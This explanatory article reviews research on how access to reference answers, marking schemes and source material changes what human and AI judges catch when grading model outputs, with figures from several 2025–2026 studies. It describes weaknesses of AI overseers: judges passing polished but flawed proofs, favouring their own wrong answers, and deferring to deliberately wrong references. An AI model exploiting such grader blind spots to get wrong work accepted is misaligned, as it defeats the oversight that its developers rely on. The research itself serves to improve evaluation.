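# How access to reference answers changes what human and AI overseers catch

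## What a reference answer tells an overseer

An overseer is any person or AI model that decides whether a piece of work is acceptable, or what is wrong with it. Examples include examiners, journal referees, programmers who review each other's code and language models that grade other language models. Many overseers work with a reference answer, which is an answer that someone has given them as correct. It may be just a final answer or a full worked solution.

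AI developers now check models' work against reference answers on a very large scale, much as teachers mark from answer keys. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason, a program compares a model's final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against stored tests. The model then learns from the pass or fail result, as Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the errors such programs make. When a simple program cannot make the comparison, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares models' outputs.

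A reference answer gives the overseer information and may also change what the overseer looks for. The answer may be wrong, or it may be one of many right answers. Researchers disagree about the net effect.

### Comparing and checking

An overseer who has a reference answer can compare a piece of work with it, which means deciding whether the two agree. The overseer can also check the work on the merits, which means judging whether each step or claim holds without comparing it with the reference.

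In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) express the difference between checking and comparing in symbols. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question. Checking a response *R* means deciding whether it belongs to *A*, while comparing means deciding whether it is equivalent to *a*, one known member of *A*. If *A* has only one member, apart from differences of wording, the two tests always agree. If *A* has several, a response that fails the comparison may still be correct.

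Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than checking it without one, because the overseer need not know how to solve the problem. Seeing that "0.5 km" and "500 m" agree takes a unit conversion, while confirming that the distance is 500 metres may mean redoing the calculation. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check. Given the reference, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so the gap on these problems has probably shrunk.

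For some tasks, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference answer. Suppose the task is to produce a network of points and links that contains a loop. An overseer can check this by following the links until they return to a point already visited. Comparing the network with a reference network is more work, because the same network can be labelled in a great many ways. A mismatch also wouldn't mean the answer was wrong, since a different network may contain a loop too.

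AI judges tend to mix comparing a response with the reference and judging for themselves whether it is correct. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) asks only for comparison, with the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself", but judges do not always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones, and the judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues also found that some judges overruled a deliberately wrong reference and graded the response correctly. A study that gives a judge a reference therefore does not measure comparison alone.

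### Five kinds of material

The reference material that overseers receive varies a good deal, which affects what they can find. Suppose a library wants a short program that calculates the fine on an overdue book, and also wants to know the fine for a book ten days late. Under its rules, the first three days are free, each later day costs 20 cents, and no fine exceeds $5.

| What the overseer holds | In the library task | What remains open |
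|---|---|---|
| Final answer | $1.40 | Whether the program works for any other number of days |
| Worked solution | 10 − 3 = 7 days; 7 × $0.20 = $1.40, which is under $5 | Whether a program built another way is also right |
| Marking scheme | One mark each for the free days, the daily rate and the $5 limit | How to mark work that does not follow these steps |
| Tests written from a known solution | 2 days gives $0; 10 days gives $1.40; 40 days gives $5 | What the program does with numbers nobody tried |
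| Source material | The library's rules | The fine itself, which the overseer must work out |

A marking scheme lists what earns or loses marks on one task, and its writer usually starts from a reference answer. Source material is what the work was supposed to follow, such as the article behind a summary or the specification of a program, and it serves as evidence rather than as an answer.

One submitted program might charge for every day, subtract 60 cents and never go below zero. This is a valid alternative, meaning correct work that differs from the reference in method, content or form. Another might omit the $5 limit but still give $1.40 for ten days. For an overseer who holds only the final answer, this is an uncovered error, meaning a real mistake that comparison with the reference does not reveal, though the 40-day test exposes it. If the worked solution is based on a misreading of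 the rules, an overseer needs the rules themselves to find out.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case in which seeing the source material changed an AI judge's verdict. A user had asked an AI assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

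Studies of proof grading suggest that worked solutions and marking schemes should not be lumped together. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a "Full" condition, in which the grader has both, with a "Blind" condition, in which it has neither. In the paper's sample problem, the task is to prove that there is some threshold N beyond which a certain property always holds. The reference solution uses one value of N, but any larger value would also work, so a grader who looked for that particular number would fail valid proofs.

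Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested the worked solution and the marking scheme separately, with proofs scored from 0 to 7. With neither, DeepSeek-R1's scores differed from the experts' by 2.84 points on average. The worked solution reduced this error only to 2.74, while the marking scheme reduced it to 1.30. For OpenAI's o3, the worked solution reduced the error more, from 1.68 to 1.33, but the marking scheme still helped more, reducing it to 1.07. Part of the scheme's advantage arises because the experts had marked with the same schemes, so the model was in effect learning their scale. The experts had instructions to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected path, not a rigid checklist, and to credit valid alternatives.

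### Measuring an overseer's mistakes

An overseer makes a false accept by passing wrong work and a false reject by failing correct work. Papers on AI training usually call these false positives and false negatives, respectively, but the names are swapped in papers on safety filters, where a "positive" is a violation.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, counts passing a wrong answer the same as failing a right one, so a lenient overseer and a harsh one can get the same score. Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90 in 100 are right, an overseer who passes everything scores 90%.

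Balanced accuracy deals with the second problem. It is the mean of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right work accepted + share of wrong work rejected)

An overseer that passes every answer gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as one that tosses a coin. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

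Researchers who compare an overseer with human experts often report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. If one rater accepts a share a of the cases and the other a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who read the same 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, so pₒ is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, which makes pₑ 0.52 and κ 0.69. The agreement scores from Chandak and colleagues are Scott's π, a similar measure that calculates pₑ from the average of the two raters' rates.

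Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges. Kappa measures how consistent two raters are with each other, and it can fall towards zero when one kind of case is rare, even if the judge handles that kind well. Kappa suits cases where expert opinion is the best standard available.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two overseers grade the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The first, the comparer, accepts only answers that resemble the reference, which are 45 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. The second, the checker, has no reference and judges each answer on its merits, accepting 57 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

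| Overseer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Balanced accuracy | κ with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparer, 45 right answers resemble the reference | 45 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 83 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Checker | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 81 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Comparer, 20 right answers resemble the reference | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 58 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The comparer and the checker start out with almost the same number of correct verdicts, 83 and 81, but they tend to make opposite mistakes. The comparer makes 15 false rejects and 2 false accepts, while the checker makes 3 false rejects and 16 false accepts. The true pass rate is 60%, but estimating it from the comparer's verdicts would give 47%, and estimating it from the checker's would give 73%.

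Now suppose only 20 of the right answers resemble the reference, perhaps because the task allows more approaches. The checker's results do not change, but the comparer's correct verdicts drop to 58, even though it is as careful as before. That is fewer than the 60 it would get by passing every answer.

The point at which the checker overtakes the comparer depends on the measure. They tie on the number of correct verdicts when 43 right answers resemble the reference, and on balanced accuracy when 36 do. At 36, the comparer accepts 60% of right work and rejects 95% of wrong work, while the checker accepts 95% of right work and rejects 60% of wrong work. Balanced accuracy can also hide the direction of error, so a study needs to report both error rates.

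Reference-based judging in practice can resemble the comparer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 answers to open-ended questions was too lenient in 5 cases and too strict in 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. About 89% of the verdicts were correct, but that accuracy figure doesn't distinguish lenient errors from strict ones.

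### Three positions and where they part

Some researchers think overseers need a reference answer, because an overseer who cannot solve a problem often cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found that AI judges without a correct reference agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

Others hold that a reference narrows judgement, because it is often just one of several acceptable answers and can draw attention away from anything it leaves out. Kumar and colleagues found that, for news summaries, a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

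A third view is that overseers can learn to check work on its merits and then judge it without a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a check on whether the faults it reported were real.

All three could be right about different tasks, since much depends on how many acceptable answers a task has. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than a third of their exam questions because they were too vague without the multiple-choice options or had more than one right answer. They kept 493 of 800 questions from one test and 126 of 198 from another. They also warn that matching answers to a reference does not suit translation, summarisation, proofs or code.

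The positions also differ on how often references are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or supported by invalid reasoning. GPT-4 had written those references, so answers verified by experts should have a lower error rate.

Even a correct and complete reference could narrow an overseer's attention. Psychologists call it anchoring when a value or answer seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it more than the evidence warrants. Something similar may have happened in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), where an AI grader sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and marked it down when the approach differed significantly.

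It is still disputed whether skill at checking answers carries over to tasks that have no reference. Overseers mostly learn and demonstrate that skill on problems with known answers, and it may fail on harder work. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without references, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

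## The case for giving overseers a reference answer

The argument for reference answers starts with exam marking, where someone who could not answer a question is a poor choice to grade it without the key. If AI judges share this weakness, they will pass too much wrong work when they have no reference. The problem should be worst on hard questions and when a judge grades a model more capable than itself.

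### Questions the judge could not answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 1,200 responses from six language models to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, whose faulty reference answers the researchers corrected. The other 160 covered business and finance. Financial analysts wrote them and their reference answers for the study, spending about an hour per question. Three people labelled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and the researchers discarded the roughly 13% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges.

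Each judge decided whether a single response was correct and, in a separate task, picked the only correct response from a pair. It did both tasks with no reference, with an answer it had written itself, and with the human-written answer. The judges had also taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels (κ) when choosing between two responses, as reported in the April 2026 version of the paper.

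| Judge | Judge's own attempt at the question | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
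| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Each pair has one correct response. If it comes first about half the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and these κ values convert to accuracy as (1 + κ)/2. Without a reference, GPT-4o chose correctly about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on questions it could not. On the questions it could not answer, accuracy fell to about 58% when it was given its own answer as the reference and rose to about 92% when it was given a human-written one.

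All five judges did better with their own answers as references on questions they had got right, but on questions they had got wrong, those answers either made no difference or made their judgments worse. The human-written reference helped all five on both kinds of question. Four of them gained much more from it on the questions they had got wrong, while Yi 1.5 34B, which judged poorly even on questions it had got right, gained about as much on both.

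Judging single responses gave similar results. Averaged over the five judges and all the questions, κ was 0.36 with no reference, 0.46 with the judge's own answer and 0.69 with the human-written one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 0.63 with human references, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers.

A judge's average score can hide the weakness. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so its rates of 89% on those questions and 65% on the rest would average about 82%. On a harder test where it could answer only 30% of the questions, the same rates would average 72%. With the human-written reference, the average would fall only from 95% to 93%.

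### Why a judge that cannot solve the task passes wrong work

A judge without a reference answer needs another standard. If it can solve the problem, it can use its own answer as the reference, but if that answer is wrong, it holds the response to a wrong standard.

One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but wrote 3 where it needed −3, and concluded that the area was 0 instead of 3. A judge that makes the same mistake will pass responses that share it and fail correct ones. This is probably why the judges' own answers didn't help on questions they had got wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges passed more of their own wrong responses than of other models' wrong responses. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or only its own answer.

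Some judges may not reach an answer they can rely on. They then have to judge a response by how it reads, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to a sample of 5,000 prompts without references. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation.

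In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found similar leniency in verdicts on whether an answer was correct. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Across three languages, the judges tended to mark wrong answers correct when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. A reversal is not always an improvement, but on a subset that people had also graded, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

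Several other studies link solving problems with judging answers. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), every model was much more likely to find the first wrong step in a solution if it had solved the problem itself, and this was true on every set of problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how accurately models solve a type of task and how accurately they check answers to it. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, were easier to check than others. A Sudoku checker only has to look for repeated digits. On another group of tasks, checking took essentially the same knowledge as solving.

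A correlation doesn't show that failing to solve a problem causes bad judging, because a confusing question could make both solving and judging harder. The experiments that supply a reference answer are better evidence because they keep the judge and the question the same, and the verdicts improve once the judge has the answer.

There is also some evidence on the other side. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which suggests that a verifier need not be as powerful as the model it checks. But a checker that passed every step unread would already match the share written correctly, so doing better takes some skill at finding errors, though not necessarily much.

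### Grading proofs

Proofs are a harder test of the case for references than business questions, because a proof may have no final answer for a judge to match, whereas a business question usually has a single figure. Ma and colleagues took 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected one proof of each problem from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, for a total of 435. Experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7. Six judges then scored them with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither.

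The table shows how far the judges' scores were from the experts', in points. The bias is in brackets and is positive when a judge is too generous on average.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
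| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |
| Mean of the six | 2.21 (+1.70) | 1.88 (+1.31) | 1.26 (+0.22) | 1.38 (+0.71) |

Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, all six judges were too generous, by 1.7 points on average. The reference solution removed less than a quarter of that bias, and the marking scheme removed most of it. A solution shows what a proof has to establish but not how much credit to give an incomplete one.

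Five of the six judges had a larger average error with both aids than with the scheme alone, though for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 the difference was well within the margin of error. Only o3 did better with both.

With neither aid, o3 was generous mainly to bad proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, its scores were 1.7 points too high on average. On proofs that deserved 5 to 7, o3 with both aids scored 0.8 points higher than o3 with neither. Any erratic grader would show some of this pattern, because scores can't go below 0 or above 7. But the pattern also depended on whether o3 could solve the problem itself. Where its own proofs had scored 2 or less, o3 without aids gave scores 1.4 points too high. Where they had scored 5 or more, o3 with both aids gave scores 0.9 points higher than o3 without them.

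Ma and colleagues read the 20 cases in which the two versions of o3 disagreed most. In 80% of them, the proof was polished but had a fundamental logical error. For one problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, o3 without aids described a proof as "essentially correct" and scored it 7. With the solution and scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and scored the proof 1.

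Proofs from weaker models make the over-scoring easier to see. Two small models attempted 36 of the problems, and about 70% of their proofs deserved 0. DeepSeek-R1's scores differed from the experts' by 3.65 points on average without aids and by 0.75 with both. For o3, the difference fell from 1.76 to 0.49. Most of the error without aids must have been over-scoring, because a proof worth 0 can't be scored too low.

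A reference answer doesn't make every judge accurate. On the main set of proofs, Llama 3.1 70B was off by 3.95 points with neither aid and by about 3.2 with one or both. It could not make much use of the material, even when it had both aids.

Instructions on how to use the material also affected the judges' error. Three judges with both aids received either flexible instructions, which let them credit valid alternatives, or strict ones, which required them to penalise any departure from the scheme. Strict instructions raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27. Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly while middling ones need firmer guidance.

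There may be a simpler explanation. Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by about a third of a point, which helps a judge that is too generous and hurts one that is not. They also made all three worse at ranking the proofs of a given problem, so the two middling judges became less lenient without getting better at telling good proofs from bad.

Better grading also helps a judge choose among proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a judge picked one. When the judge only sorted proofs into correct and incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48 points out of 7. When the judge used both aids and took the median of five scores, its picks averaged 4.14. Perfect selection would have averaged 4.62. Part of that gain comes from the finer scale and the repeated scoring, but a judge that used the 0–7 scale without aids did significantly worse than judges with a marking scheme.

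### The circularity objection

In both main studies, the people who supplied the "true" verdicts worked from the same material as the judges. Krumdick and colleagues showed their labellers the reference answer and told them to "always enter the grade as if the reference is correct". Labellers who spotted an error in the reference were to report it in a separate note. This arrangement is common. For example, under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders were to count an answer as correct if it meant the same as one of the reference answers.

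The study measures correctness by agreement with the key, so errors in the key can distort its results. If a key is wrong, the labeller and a judge that has the key will make the same mistake, and the study will record a success. A judge that gets the question right without the key will be marked wrong. Faulty keys also affect the split between questions a judge could and could not answer. When a judge's correct answer differs from a faulty key, the study puts the question in the "could not answer" group, and the judge's sound verdicts on it then look like errors.

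The study's analysts wrote questions meant to have one unambiguous answer, and at least two checks confirmed each business reference, so a final answer that disagreed with the reference was probably wrong. But under the labelling rules, a response whose final answer matched the reference still failed if its intermediate steps disagreed, so a valid alternative method could count as an error.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges reference answers that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on the judge and the labeller reading the same text. Average κ was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human-written ones and 0.36 with none, so about three quarters of the gain remained when the judge and the labeller read different versions. Both versions still gave the same result, so the comparison removes only the effect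 of shared wording and working. The finding is also useful in practice, because checking a model's answer usually takes less work than writing one from scratch.

The overlap was greater for proofs. The experts had the reference solution, the marking scheme and, if they wanted it, an AI-generated judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by giving o3 the reference solution with a new scheme that the experts had not used.

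| Material given to o3 | Mean error | Bias | Share of the error reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | – |
| Solution and the experts' scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 100% |
| Solution and a new scheme from the same model | 1.16 | +0.22 | 73% |
| Solution and a new scheme written by o3 | 1.20 | +0.02 | 68% |

About 70% of the improvement remained when the scheme changed. That figure may slightly overstate the real benefit, because the new schemes came from the same solutions the experts had read. The correction for leniency depended less on the scheme, and either new scheme removed at least three quarters of the bias. A judge therefore doesn't need the experts' own scheme to stop most of its over-scoring, but it does need that scheme to match their scores most closely.

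In these two studies, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain remains after accounting for the part of the objection that anyone has tested. A fuller test requires verdicts from people who never saw the reference.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, come close to this. They used five existing datasets of human choices between two responses. Most of the datasets had no reference answers, and the researchers had GPT-4o write new ones. Eleven weaker models then predicted the human choices with 79.1% accuracy when given a reference, up from 73.7% without one.

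This 5.4-point gain is much smaller than the jumps in the business questions. Unlike those questions, many of these tasks test how well a response follows instructions, and a reference is less decisive for judging that. The gain depended on telling judges how to use the reference. When an older prompt included the reference without these instructions, accuracy was 74.0%, barely above the 73.3% judges reached with references they had written themselves.

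References also helped in training. Shi and colleagues trained two small models on the models' own verdicts, with and without references. On two widely used chatbot tests, the models trained with references scored 5.3 and 3.6 points higher on average.

### What newer judges show

The judge models in the two main studies are now old. Newer models can solve many more problems themselves, so they should need a reference less, at least on questions they can solve.

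Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, as a judge on questions it could not answer. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, an alternative to silicon cells. Instead of relying on human labels, they used software to calculate the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Some questions require a figure from a single paper, and others a median or a trend across hundreds of papers. Six AI systems produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. Opus and two small Qwen models judged the responses with the calculated answer, with the text passages and database queries behind each response, or with nothing extra.

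| Judge | Extra material | κ with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages and queries | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages and queries | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
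| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages and queries | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without the computed answers, both small judges ranked a system that answered from memory as the best of the six, though only 4.2% of its answers were right. This is broadly consistent with the older studies.

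Opus, by contrast, was more strict than lenient without a reference, failing 31% of right answers and passing only 11% of wrong ones. Because wrong answers were far more common, it still made more false accepts (about 400) than false rejects (about 280). Judges without references are therefore not always lenient, and a capable one may reject an answer it cannot confirm.

How often Opus accepted a wrong answer depended on what the answer looked like. One of the six systems could query the database, and Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. When Opus could read the queries and their results, it found mistakes such as using a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. When it had the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%.

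The score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues gave Opus the computed answer and the margin of error that their software used to define a correct response, so it only had to repeat the software's comparison. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.65 with no help, 0.85 with background knowledge and 0.92 with the reference answer instead. The researchers similarly call part of the reference's advantage "mechanical", because a correct answer repeats the reference and is therefore easy for the judge to pass.

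The more telling result in the solar-cell study is that, without the computed answer, Opus did no better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over the years. It had only eight passages to work from, which aren't enough for any judge to calculate a median over hundreds of papers.

Some of its errors instead arose because the questions did not always specify whether special kinds of cell counted, or what lighting the measurements had to use. The computed answer and its rules made this clear. A reference can therefore help a judge understand the question, even if the judge could have found the answer alone, though a clearer question might help in the same way.

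Newer judges also gain from references on much easier material. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) covers questions from textbooks and from GCSE and A-level exams, usually taken in England at 16 and 18. Providing the official solution cut GPT-5.2's average marking error from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%, and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok improved too, though Grok only from 11.2% to 10.1%. These models can presumably solve most school physics problems, so the solution probably helped by showing what the examiners expected. The judges also deferred to solutions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and some then gave correct answers almost no marks.

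## The case that a reference answer narrows judgement

On business and solar-cell questions, the references that helped judges most were for questions with one right answer. Many tasks have more than one good answer. Ten people summarising the same news story will write ten different summaries, several of which may be faultless, and an overseer with one of them as a reference learns little about the other nine.

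### A correct summary that made a judge worse

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of such a reference with FRANK, a public collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. FRANK also has a human-written summary of every article, which served as the reference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 summaries under four conditions: the summary alone, with the article, with the reference summary, or with both. The researchers scored its reports on 632 sentences, 320 of which contained an error.

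| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article or the reference summary, the judge flagged most sentences, whether they were right or wrong. The article helped the judge accept correct sentences. The reference summary alone did not, and the small rise in wrongly flagged sentences, from 80% to 85%, may be noise. Adding the reference summary to the article removed about three quarters of the article's benefit.

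This loss came from false rejections, not missed errors. With both the reference and the article, the judge flagged about 122 more correct sentences than it did with the article alone, more than doubling its false rejections. It also caught about 28 more wrong sentences, which slightly reduced its false acceptances.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this to what the reference leaves out. Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a bridge, what the bridge will cost, and that residents objected. The reference summary covers the approval and the cost. Another summary, just as accurate, covers the approval and the objections. A judge that compares the two finds no mention of objections in the reference and marks the sentence about them as unsupported.

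This explains the result for the reference alone, but a judge with both documents could have found the objections in the article. The researchers suggest that it compared the two summaries because that was easier. Summaries are similar in length and form, while checking against an article means searching for a relevant passage that may not exist. They present this as an interpretation of their measurements, in which the judge with both documents behaved more like the judge with only the reference. Its rate of flagging correct sentences was 15 points from the reference-only rate and 39 points from the article-only rate.

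Another of their experiments fits the first part of the explanation. The judge checked answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages. It made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer when it had the right passages, 12.4 when it had none, and 20.9 when it had passages that belonged to a different question. The judge seems to have expected the answer to match whatever passages it was given.

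The news result was stable across two further runs of the reference conditions, which gave balanced accuracies within 0.01 of the first. But it comes from one collection and one judge, the cheapest of the three the researchers used elsewhere in the paper. They counted a sentence as flagged if the judge objected to it in any of three readings, which raises false rejects in every condition. A small language model matched each complaint to a sentence, and no person checked the matches, though a stricter matching rule put the four conditions in the same order.

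All three authors work for the company Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before running each reference condition, but kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm this. They also did not compare different instructions for using the reference, and a judge told to expect other good summaries might have done better.

### Questions with one acceptable answer

The same paper reports the opposite result for the single-answer questions mentioned earlier, where the judge did better with the reference (0.919) than with the source knowledge (0.852). Adding the reference to the source knowledge raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, whereas adding the reference to the news article had lowered it by 0.151.

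Kumar and colleagues caution that part of this advantage is "mechanical". About three quarters of the gain in balanced accuracy came from fewer false rejects, which is the mechanical part. They consider it fairer to compare the share of wrong answers caught, where the reference was only slightly better than the source knowledge, at 88.2% against 85.0%.

They conclude that a reference helps where it fixes the one acceptable answer and does harm where it is one acceptable answer among many.

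Withholding the reference may not be enough to keep a judge open to other answers. When the judge saw the question and the answer, but neither the reference nor the source knowledge, it rejected 54% of correct answers. When it saw only the answer, it rejected 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, although Kumar and colleagues had predicted a fall. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which then acted as an internal reference. This is only a possible explanation, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

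### Translations and stories

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of writing that allow the writer different amounts of freedom. GPT-4 rated machine-written texts with no reference, with a human-written reference, and with an "adapted" reference, which is one of the replies discussed below. The table shows how closely GPT-4's ranking of the texts matched people's ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation). It also shows how similar in meaning the human reference was to the texts, as measured automatically.

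| Task | Similarity of human reference | No reference | Human reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Describing structured data | 59 | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Summarisation | 24 | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

The human reference helped judges most on translation and clearly hurt them on story endings. The harm was worse for a smaller judge that the researchers had trained for the job. Its agreement on stories fell from 0.257 to 0.088.

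A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, but they all have to convey the same content, so one good translation is a fair guide to the rest. Acceptable endings to a story can differ in content. In one example, the story begins with a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. The human-written ending has the child choke and recover, while the ending under review has him drop some apples. So the number of acceptable answers seems to matter less than how much they resemble each other.

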